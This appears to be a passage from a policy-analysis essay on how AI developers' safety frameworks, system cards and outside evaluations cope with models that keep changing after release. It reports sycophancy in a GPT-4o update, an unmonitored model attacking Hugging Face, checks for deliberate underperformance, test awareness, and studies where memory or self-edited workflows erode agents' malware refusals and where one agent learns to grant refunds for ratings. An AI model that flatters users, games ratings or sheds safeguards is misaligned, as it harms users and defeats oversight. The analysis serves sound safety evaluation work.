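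Two details in the framework's appendices are relevant to learning systems, although OpenAI probably didn't have such systems in mind. One possible argument that a misaligned model is safe is that it can't persist long enough to do harm, and the suggested safeguards include "limiting persistence or state". A system with long-term memory, or with weights that change through use, persists more, which weakens this argument. OpenAI would then have to rely more on other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's actions.

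OpenAI's security requirements for High models include a formal process for changes to its systems, applications and infrastructure. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve a change before it goes live, keep a record, and have a way to reverse it. If OpenAI applied the same process to every change in a model's weights, it would have many of the controls the coding assistant lacks. But the clause comes under secure software development, and OpenAI probably doesn't mean it to cover what a model learns.

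OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement hardly depends on a fixed model, much like Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is for a model generation's worth of progress to take one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and for this pace to continue for several months. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 rate.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

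In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but the new document is more explicit about what happens to an assessment after release.

It also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. It sorts models into three risk tiers. For cybersecurity, the top two tiers are worded much like High and Critical.

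OpenAI still tests covered models before deployment. It runs automated evaluations and considers other evidence, such as expert testing, before deciding whether a model has reached a new tier. In both documents, OpenAI treats one-time capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. For example, a new scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) can make the same weights more useful a year after release.

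This is a good reason for caution, but the lower bound assumes that the weights stay fixed. A model that could write a working exploit on day 0 can still write one on day 180 if its weights haven't changed, but it may have forgotten how if it has kept learning. An old test therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on what a changing model can do.

Under the most useful clause, when OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification may no longer hold. For the coding assistant, the company could write on day 0 that its case depends on the assistant solving fewer than 20% of the exploit problems and refusing at least 95% of a fixed set of malware requests. An automatic test could check both conditions every night, however many updates there had been. In the invented example, the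 first condition would fail at about night 50.

OpenAI doesn't require the conditions to be that precise, though. "A significant increase in cyber capability" would also be a foreseeable condition, and the company would still have to decide what counts as significant. The clause also doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish the conditions or say how often it will check them.

Under a separate clause, for models subject to EU law, OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are a material change in capability through further post-training, a riskier use or integration of the model, and a serious incident. Nightly learning is a form of post-training, so the clause covers the assistant in principle.

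There is a calendar as well. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- It considers the model similarly safe or safer, as defined in the EU's code of practice.

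The first exception counts changes since the report's last update, so small changes add up until OpenAI writes a new one. This is better than comparing each version only with the one before. But OpenAI only has to decide whether the changes are material, and the clause doesn't require it to rerun any particular test first.

Under the second exception, a company that improves its assistant every night might never have to update its report, because it always plans to release something better within a month. But the exception applies only if each nightly version counts as a new model, and then each version also needs tests before deployment. Neither OpenAI document has a rule that would stop a company from counting the versions as new models when it claims the exception and as the same model when it decides whether to test.

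OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. Those are the right times to test, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, is still exploratory, but it depends much less on a fixed model than its approach to other risks. OpenAI thinks that monitoring and other protections around the model may work better than testing it before deployment, and monitoring how people use a system can continue while the system changes.

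### Astra and the framework OpenAI promised

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It seems not to have done so in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had concluded this the night before, after evaluations over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

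On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Two weeks later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

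Press reports described a more drastic change to the framework than OpenAI's own post did. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI thought the document, mostly written in December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI wrote only that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. By OpenAI's description, the existing clauses on updates could stay.

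The breach in the headline happened in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI hadn't been running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Safeguards that begin only when a developer recognises a danger generally have this weakness, which affects a model in training as much as one that is changing in service.

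OpenAI's later publications are mostly about training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

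On 18 November, OpenAI set out its safeguards by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. During external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale.

These stages extend assessment to well before a release, which is an improvement on a single test at launch. But the coding assistant is in research and external deployment at the same time, and a model can't stay in an isolated environment while serving the public. The company could train a copy separately and test it before putting it into service, much as Cursor does with Composer. That would restore the usual order of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, but at a much faster pace.

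It is unclear how firmly the framework binds OpenAI. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance and so "the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection has some force here because if the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works on release day, it's hard to say how much a later change would have to weaken the safeguard before OpenAI had to act.

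### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses the interval between tests more directly. It describes dangerous abilities as Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests, which are meant to detect that a model is getting close to one while there is still time to prepare.

In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The alert level had to leave enough room for whatever a model might gain before the next test. In simple form:

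alert level ≤ danger level − (fastest daily gain × days between tests).

The invented assistant gains 0.2 points a day. If it becomes dangerous when it can solve 40% of the exploit problems, testing every 90 days requires an alert level of at most 40 − 18 = 22%. The assistant scores 28% on the day-90 test, so the company is warned 60 days before the assistant becomes dangerous. Testing every 180 days would require an alert level of at most 40 − 36 = 4%. The assistant was already above that on day 0, so the alert would be on from the start and would give the company no useful information.

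The formula only works if the company has a decent estimate of how fast the model can improve. That is difficult to estimate with planned training, and probably harder when the training data depends on what users happen to do. Still, a company using the formula has to choose its interval and safety margin together.

Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework dropped the numerical intervals. Under the September 2025 text, the company assesses a new frontier model around its first external deployment, and assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This rule explicitly covers updates but has the same problem as OpenAI's, since someone must first notice that performance is materially better. Google DeepMind may have changed the wording since.

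### Where other developers differ

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organisation METR, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as an element these policies share. Its examples are tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies differ a great deal in how firmly they require tests after deployment.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, is unusually firm about retesting. Microsoft commits to repeating its initial capability tests at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. A model that shows frontier-level abilities then gets a deeper assessment. The six-month schedule is close to the rule that Anthropic dropped in 2026, and it avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule because nobody has to suspect a change before running the tests. The gap between tests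 is long for a product that learns every night, but each round would at least test the current model.

xAI differs in what it measures. In its August 2025 framework, some of the targets concern how a model behaves, such as answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. A target like this could catch the coding assistant's loss of refusals, but only if the company ran the test again after release. A model can also meet a target on a known set of questions while failing on others.

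Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, given the other tools people already have. This assessment can go out of date as the rest of the world changes, even if the model doesn't. A related clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

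### The clauses side by side

In the table, a clause *survives* in-service learning if a company could apply it to whichever version is currently in use. It *fails* if it depends on a release that has already happened, or on someone recognising a new model. It is *too vague* if the result depends on how one reads an undefined word such as "significant" or "material". The Google DeepMind and Microsoft rows describe those companies' 2025 texts.

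| Developer and text | What it assesses | When | When safeguards fall due | What reopens the assessment | Under in-service learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public models, and some internal ones | Every 3–6 months, and when a significantly more capable model appears | Anthropic decides, after assessing the risk | The next scheduled report; a noteworthy change to safeguards | **Survives:** the schedule. **Fails:** reports prompted by a new model. **Too vague:** whether lost refusals count as a changed safeguard |
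| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New or updated deployments | Before deployment | High: before deployment. Critical: during development too | Changed deployment conditions; an unexpected rise in capability; evidence of failing safeguards | **Survives:** the review of failing safeguards. **Fails:** the High deadline, if updates don't count as deployments. **Too vague:** incremental updates |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Models covered by the new laws | Before deployment | Before deployment, if the remaining risk is too high | Material damage to the case for accepting the risk; a six-monthly decision | **Survives:** recorded conditions, if they are measurable. **Fails:** the one-time test as a lower bound. **Too vague:** "materially changed" |
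| Google DeepMind | Frontier models and later versions | Around first external deployment | Before external deployment, once a model reaches a critical level | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | **Fails:** the assessment at first deployment. **Too vague:** the rule for later versions |
| Microsoft | Frontier models | During and after pretraining, before deployment, then at least every six months | Before deployment, at high or critical risk | The six-monthly tests | **Survives:** the six-monthly tests. **Fails:** the deadline for safeguards, if a model becomes dangerous after deployment |

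## What do system cards and outside tests vouch for after an update?

Whichever framework a company uses, most of the public evidence about a model comes from its system card. Outside organisations add their own tests, often on a copy they received before release. In the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan (2025) argued, earlier than Barez, that a model card goes out of date if the model keeps changing. Chan added that current tests are too expensive to repeat continually.

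The first half of Chan's argument applies to any update, including an ordinary one that the developer plans and tests. The second half depends on how often the model changes. A company that updates a model five times a year could run five rounds of testing, but the maker of the coding assistant would need about 180 rounds in six months.

### Which checkpoint did the developer test?

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, the company saves "snapshots", or checkpoints, at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless otherwise specified, the results in the card come from the final snapshot with safeguards. Customers presumably received these weights.

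For capability thresholds, Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints during training, then bases its decision on the version it intends to release and on the trend leading up to it. The earlier checkpoints can help reveal a model that is deliberately underperforming. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a check of this kind from an earlier system card. Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, and asked another Claude model to look for signs of refusal or deliberate error. Researchers then read the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit cases.

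Some of Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 5 also depend on a different model. On automated tests related to novel chemical and biological weapons, Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still placed Opus 5 below the threshold because other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. If Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5, it would have to reassess Opus 5, even if Opus 5 had stayed the same.

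OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how it treats older models, though it doesn't open with a comparable rule about checkpoints. Its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch, so they may differ from the scores published at the time. For example, the card reports that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding work, but Sol's own card may cover a different version of Sol from the one in that comparison. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and datasets change.

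The two companies also differ in how much of the system they test. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests on Astra without the system-level safeguards used in the product. Those results still apply if OpenAI later loosens a filter, but may not once it changes the weights. Anthropic normally tests with safeguards in place. Where these are filters rather than safety training, changing a filter could make the results out of date even if the weights stay the same.

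### What do developers amend afterwards?

Anthropic had recorded no amendments to the Opus 5 card by the day after it came out. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and Anthropic has amended several of its other cards. Most of the amendments correct the document:

- In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company had stated that it trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It had in fact also trained on the public test set. The published scores came from a separate set that it hadn't trained on.
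- In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also changed a promise about "all future models" to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of its original commitment.
- In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model. It also corrected its account of an outside assessment, which hadn't followed the latest version of the assessor's report.
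- In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test.
- OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release, because it had set up the test wrongly.

These changes are useful, and a public change log is much better than a silent edit. But a recent date in a change log doesn't mean anyone has retested the model.

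In other September amendments, OpenAI reported Astra's results on revised versions of some alignment tests, which check whether a model respects the limits people set for it. It also added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. Within 26 days of publication, the card went from covering one model to covering four products.

At least once, a developer seems to have amended a card because the system had changed. According to an unofficial copy of the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic added a note that some concerns about the model's welfare applied to an earlier version of its safeguards.

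### Snapshots and aliases

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Developers offer two kinds of model name in the API. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one snapshot, meaning one set of weights. An alias, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever snapshot the developer chooses, and the developer can switch it to a newer one without any change in the customer's software.

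A customer who picks a snapshot gets the same weights until the developer retires it. The customer's own test results stay valid longer, but the customer misses improvements in later versions. A customer who picks an alias gets a model the developer currently recommends but has to watch for changes. Neither option guarantees identical answers, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random and the developer may change filters outside the model.

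People who use a chatbot in an app usually can't pick a snapshot, so the product name works like an alias. The coding assistant's name is an alias that points to a different snapshot every night.

Two names can also refer to one model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

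### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated version under the same name. It made no special announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

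OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

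OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the update:

- **Automated tests** of ability and behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Flattery of ordinary users was outside their scope.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
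- **Expert testers** had mixed impressions. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good results, and it chose the results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The successful user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ratings. Chan warns of a similar problem with models that learn continually. If a model learns from an evaluation's feedback, it may adapt to that evaluation, and a good score is then weaker evidence about anything beyond it.

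OpenAI watched the new version for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the written instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had the old weights.

Outsiders had trouble telling what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and thought the differences might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday as an emergency measure, so some of the differences may have been part of the fix. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the model clearly violated the company's specification for its behaviour, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

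The Preparedness Framework wouldn't have caught the problem, because flattery isn't among the dangerous abilities it covers. OpenAI reserved public system cards for "big new launches", so users had no new card to read. The company admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for expert testers and, in some cases, an early test phase that users could join. The promise most relevant to later updates was to announce all of them, even subtle ones, and explain their known limitations.

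Later that month, OpenAI published a web page of safety results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company's explanation that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", while the page would let it share results on an ongoing basis. OpenAI promised to refresh the page "periodically", which does not commit it to publishing new results with every update.

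### Releases with a late card or none

Two other models launched that spring without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API in mid-April and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

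OpenAI's explanation has some merit. If a company has already tested a stronger model and found it acceptable, a weaker one is unlikely to bring new dangerous abilities. But a weaker model can still refuse less often or flatter more, and tests of the stronger model don't show whether it will. Anthropic took a different approach with Opus 5. It judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5 but still published a system card of more than 190 pages. Its policy does allow it to leave out expensive studies for models that don't advance the frontier.

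Google's explanation is weaker. "Experimental" describes the developer's plans for a product, and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Early access can help a company find faults, but that is also a reason to tell early users what it has and hasn't tested. Both labels pose a practical problem for updated models, because the developer decides which one applies and could call almost any update experimental or short of the frontier.

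### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Both attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

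| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at The Last Ones | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum tokens per attempt | 100 million | 100 million |
| Complete attacks | 3 | 6 |
| "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Prompts, tools and other software | Described only in part | Not confirmed as identical |

The number of attempts and the token limit match. AISI doesn't confirm that everything else does, so a better set-up could account for some of the gain.

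Chance could too. By the method used earlier for the coding assistant's nightly scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.21,

or 21 percentage points. The gain of 30 points is only about 1.4 times that, so 20 attempts at one task can't establish that the newer checkpoint is stronger.

Other results make it much more likely that the improvement was real. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

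AISI took the result as a sign that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. That is correct, but Epoch AI identifies the earlier version as an internal checkpoint and the newer, stronger one as the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. The Decoder also reported that the partners had received the newer checkpoint.

If this is right, AISI's first published figures described a weaker model than the one partners already had, and the two results don't show a model improving after release. Anthropic's card covered the final snapshot unless it specified otherwise, so two reports about "Claude Mythos Preview" from the same month could be based on different weights. As Epoch AI pointed out, people who argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong. Some were relying on tests of the early version.

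### What do outside testers receive?

The Mythos case arose partly from how pre-release testing works. Outside testers need access while the developer is still finishing the model, so they may get an earlier checkpoint. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative" version of Astra. It had three days in total, including two with high-volume access to a checkpoint whose chain of thought, or written reasoning, it could read.

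Apollo found few cases of misbehaviour but didn't consider this substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples expressed this awareness. A longer testing period wouldn't eliminate this awareness, but it would give testers time to try more realistic situations.

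AISI also tested Astra before release, but it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks. The summaries of Astra's reasoning were unreliable, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI could read the full reasoning, so AISI would have had less information than OpenAI wherever it relied on summaries.

Testing a near-final checkpoint is often good enough. If the last few days of training only correct small faults, the final model will have much the same dangerous abilities, and waiting for it would leave testers less time. For Mythos Preview, though, the difference between two checkpoints seems to have been large. Anthropic said it had included outside results in its overall risk assessment. Results from the weaker checkpoint would have understated the danger, although Anthropic also tested the final snapshot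 itself.

Testers sometimes get access to a later version, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. But none of the September entries in OpenAI's change log for Astra mentions a repeat of the outside tests. Apollo's results in the card therefore still apply to a checkpoint close to the one OpenAI released on 3 September, regardless of what OpenAI has changed since.

### Which statements expire first?

Safeguard test results are usually the first to go out of date, because attackers keep finding new ways around refusals even when the developer changes nothing. OpenAI tested Astra and two older models against a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and the older models refused less often. OpenAI said this was expected and didn't represent ordinary use. Still, the comparison shows why a high refusal rate in an old card is weak evidence of how a model handles attacks that people invented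 later. A new filter, system prompt or set of weights can also change the results suddenly.

Scores for ordinary behaviour, such as honesty or flattery, are valid only while the model's weights and instructions stay the same. The GPT-4o update changed them within two days, and OpenAI had no sycophancy score that could have alerted anyone.

Scores for dangerous abilities are more reliable because they remain a lower bound on what the model can do as long as its weights stay the same. After an update, the old score may be too low, as with Mythos Preview, or too high. Claims that one model is safer or weaker than another are no longer supported once either model changes.

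Claims about the training process stay accurate longest, because no update can change how the developer trained the original version. They can still be wrong from the start, as with the Opus 4.5 benchmark data, and an update can leave them incomplete. On day 180, the coding assistant's card would still accurately describe how the company trained the day-0 model, but it would omit the 180 rounds of training on users' choices that had since taught the assistant when to refuse.

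## How far can a deployed system move from what was tested?

Researchers have measured how behaviour changes when the software around a model changes, when an agent stores experience, and when further training alters the weights. Some of the changes were very large, but some systems barely changed. Most of the experiments were stress tests, so they are better at showing what can happen than how often it happens in ordinary use.

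### Same weights, different surroundings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. People can solve all of the games. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can still see of earlier turns.

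In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline runs used different reasoning settings as well ("max" for the lower score, "high" for the higher one), so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
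|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The outlet's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard harness, and so credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

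The games have fixed rules and goals, so this result doesn't mean that better context management would add 36 points to a score for cyberattacks. But a long attack on a network also involves keeping track of many steps, so the harness probably makes some difference there too. Changing the harness also doesn't create a new model version to test.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that rules written for models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose framework consists largely of such rules. They describe three current sources of "non-model gains": spending more computation on each answer, building better software around the model, and giving it restricted assets such as classified data. For example, Google's Big Sleep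 combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. Such gains cost little compared with training a new model. Anyone can copy a good set-up once it is published, and a developer can't try every set-up before release.

Goemans and colleagues concede that most products built on frontier models don't advance what AI can do. They want other rules to complement the rules for models, not replace them, and they call for better ways to measure gains that come from outside the model. Their examples show that these gains exist and are sometimes large, but not what share of dangerous capability comes from them.

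### Agents that store experience

Stored memory can weaken an agent's refusals even if everything it remembers is harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% without these memories to 54.4% with them, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so the agent presumably tried to comply in some of these cases and failed.

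A possible explanation is that memories lengthen the prompt, and models often handle long inputs less reliably. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the memories with equally long additions to the system's instructions. The table gives, for each condition, the percentage of harmful web tasks on which the agent failed to stay safe.

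| Model | No memories | With memories | Equally long prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone added at most 3 points. In a related experiment with a fixed set of memories, Zhao and colleagues compared seven models on three safety benchmarks, and all 21 scores got worse. A change of five or six points in one model could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all 21 declines.

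Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the agents' saved records of finished tasks, which show how to proceed but rarely when to stop. But some of the decline reflected a gain in competence. On a test with household tasks, they examined the cases in which memory had turned a safe response from Claude 4.5 Sonnet into an unsafe one. In 39% of them, the main cause was that the memories had corrected the format of the agent's output, so it could now carry out a task it had previously been failing. A developer that measured only refusals would misread this change.

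When the agents also saved examples of refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but also began refusing harmless requests. Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, telling their coding agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

A rising number of failures doesn't prove that memory caused them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on an Enron mailbox from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated both with and without memory, while the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. To separate the two causes, the researchers saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything from the test. They counted a failure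 only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

By this method, the effect of memory depended heavily on its design. In two invented office scenarios, systems that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of roughly 30–50% as their histories grew. The failure rate of a system that kept only recent exchanges stayed flat, often at 10–20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions didn't remove the upward trend, so most of the increase came from the amount of stored content. The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, and they warn against treating the rates as estimates of how often deployed assistants fail.

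They also tested agents that could use a computer's files and command line. On 20 programming tasks, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as routine notes accumulated. Claude Opus 4.6 changed least and Claude Haiku 4.5 most. GPT-5.4 reached an exposure rate of 10% on one platform and 30% on another. The difference is only four tasks, but it hints that the same model with the same notes can behave differently in different software.

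A monitor that checked the retrieved memories before the assistant answered caught 97–98% of the failures in the two invented office scenarios. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant answer without its memory, but if a person had to check each alarm, the false ones would waste a lot of time.

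Other benchmarks measure how models handle memories without showing how the memories got there. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models long-term memories about a user. At least half of the models flattered the user in 97% or more of the samples designed to provoke flattery, and at least half brought personal information into an unrelated conversation in 53% or more of the samples designed to cause that. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) added misleading memories and biased feedback, and found that fixed safety instructions didn't provide enough protection.

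The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its ratings, and tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a full assessment at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this that refunds earn good ratings. The test was small, but the logs support this explanation.

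### Agents that change their own tools and workflows

Some agents also rewrite the procedure they follow. Shao and colleagues let an automatic system improve an agent's workflow for coding problems over 20 rounds. The agent refused only 36.3% of requests for malicious code before the changes and 5.6% afterwards, while the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The new workflow made three attempts at a problem and combined them into a final answer. The combining step favoured detailed answers, so it could choose working malware over a harmless imitation. Yet nothing in the workflow looked dangerous, so a reviewer reading the description of the change would probably have approved it.

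In another experiment, agents wrote a tool for one task and could then reuse it in a more sensitive one. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time on average. Some tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agents used them without the necessary checks. The experiment shows how a small mistake can last once an agent saves it as a tool, but it doesn't measure drift because it has no earlier state to compare with.

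Agents were also bad at judging whether other people's tools were safe. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.28% of these copies. When directly instructed to check for danger, that model rejected 69.0%. An agent that adds tools after deployment could therefore introduce a vulnerability that no test of its original tools would reveal.

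### Small changes to the weights

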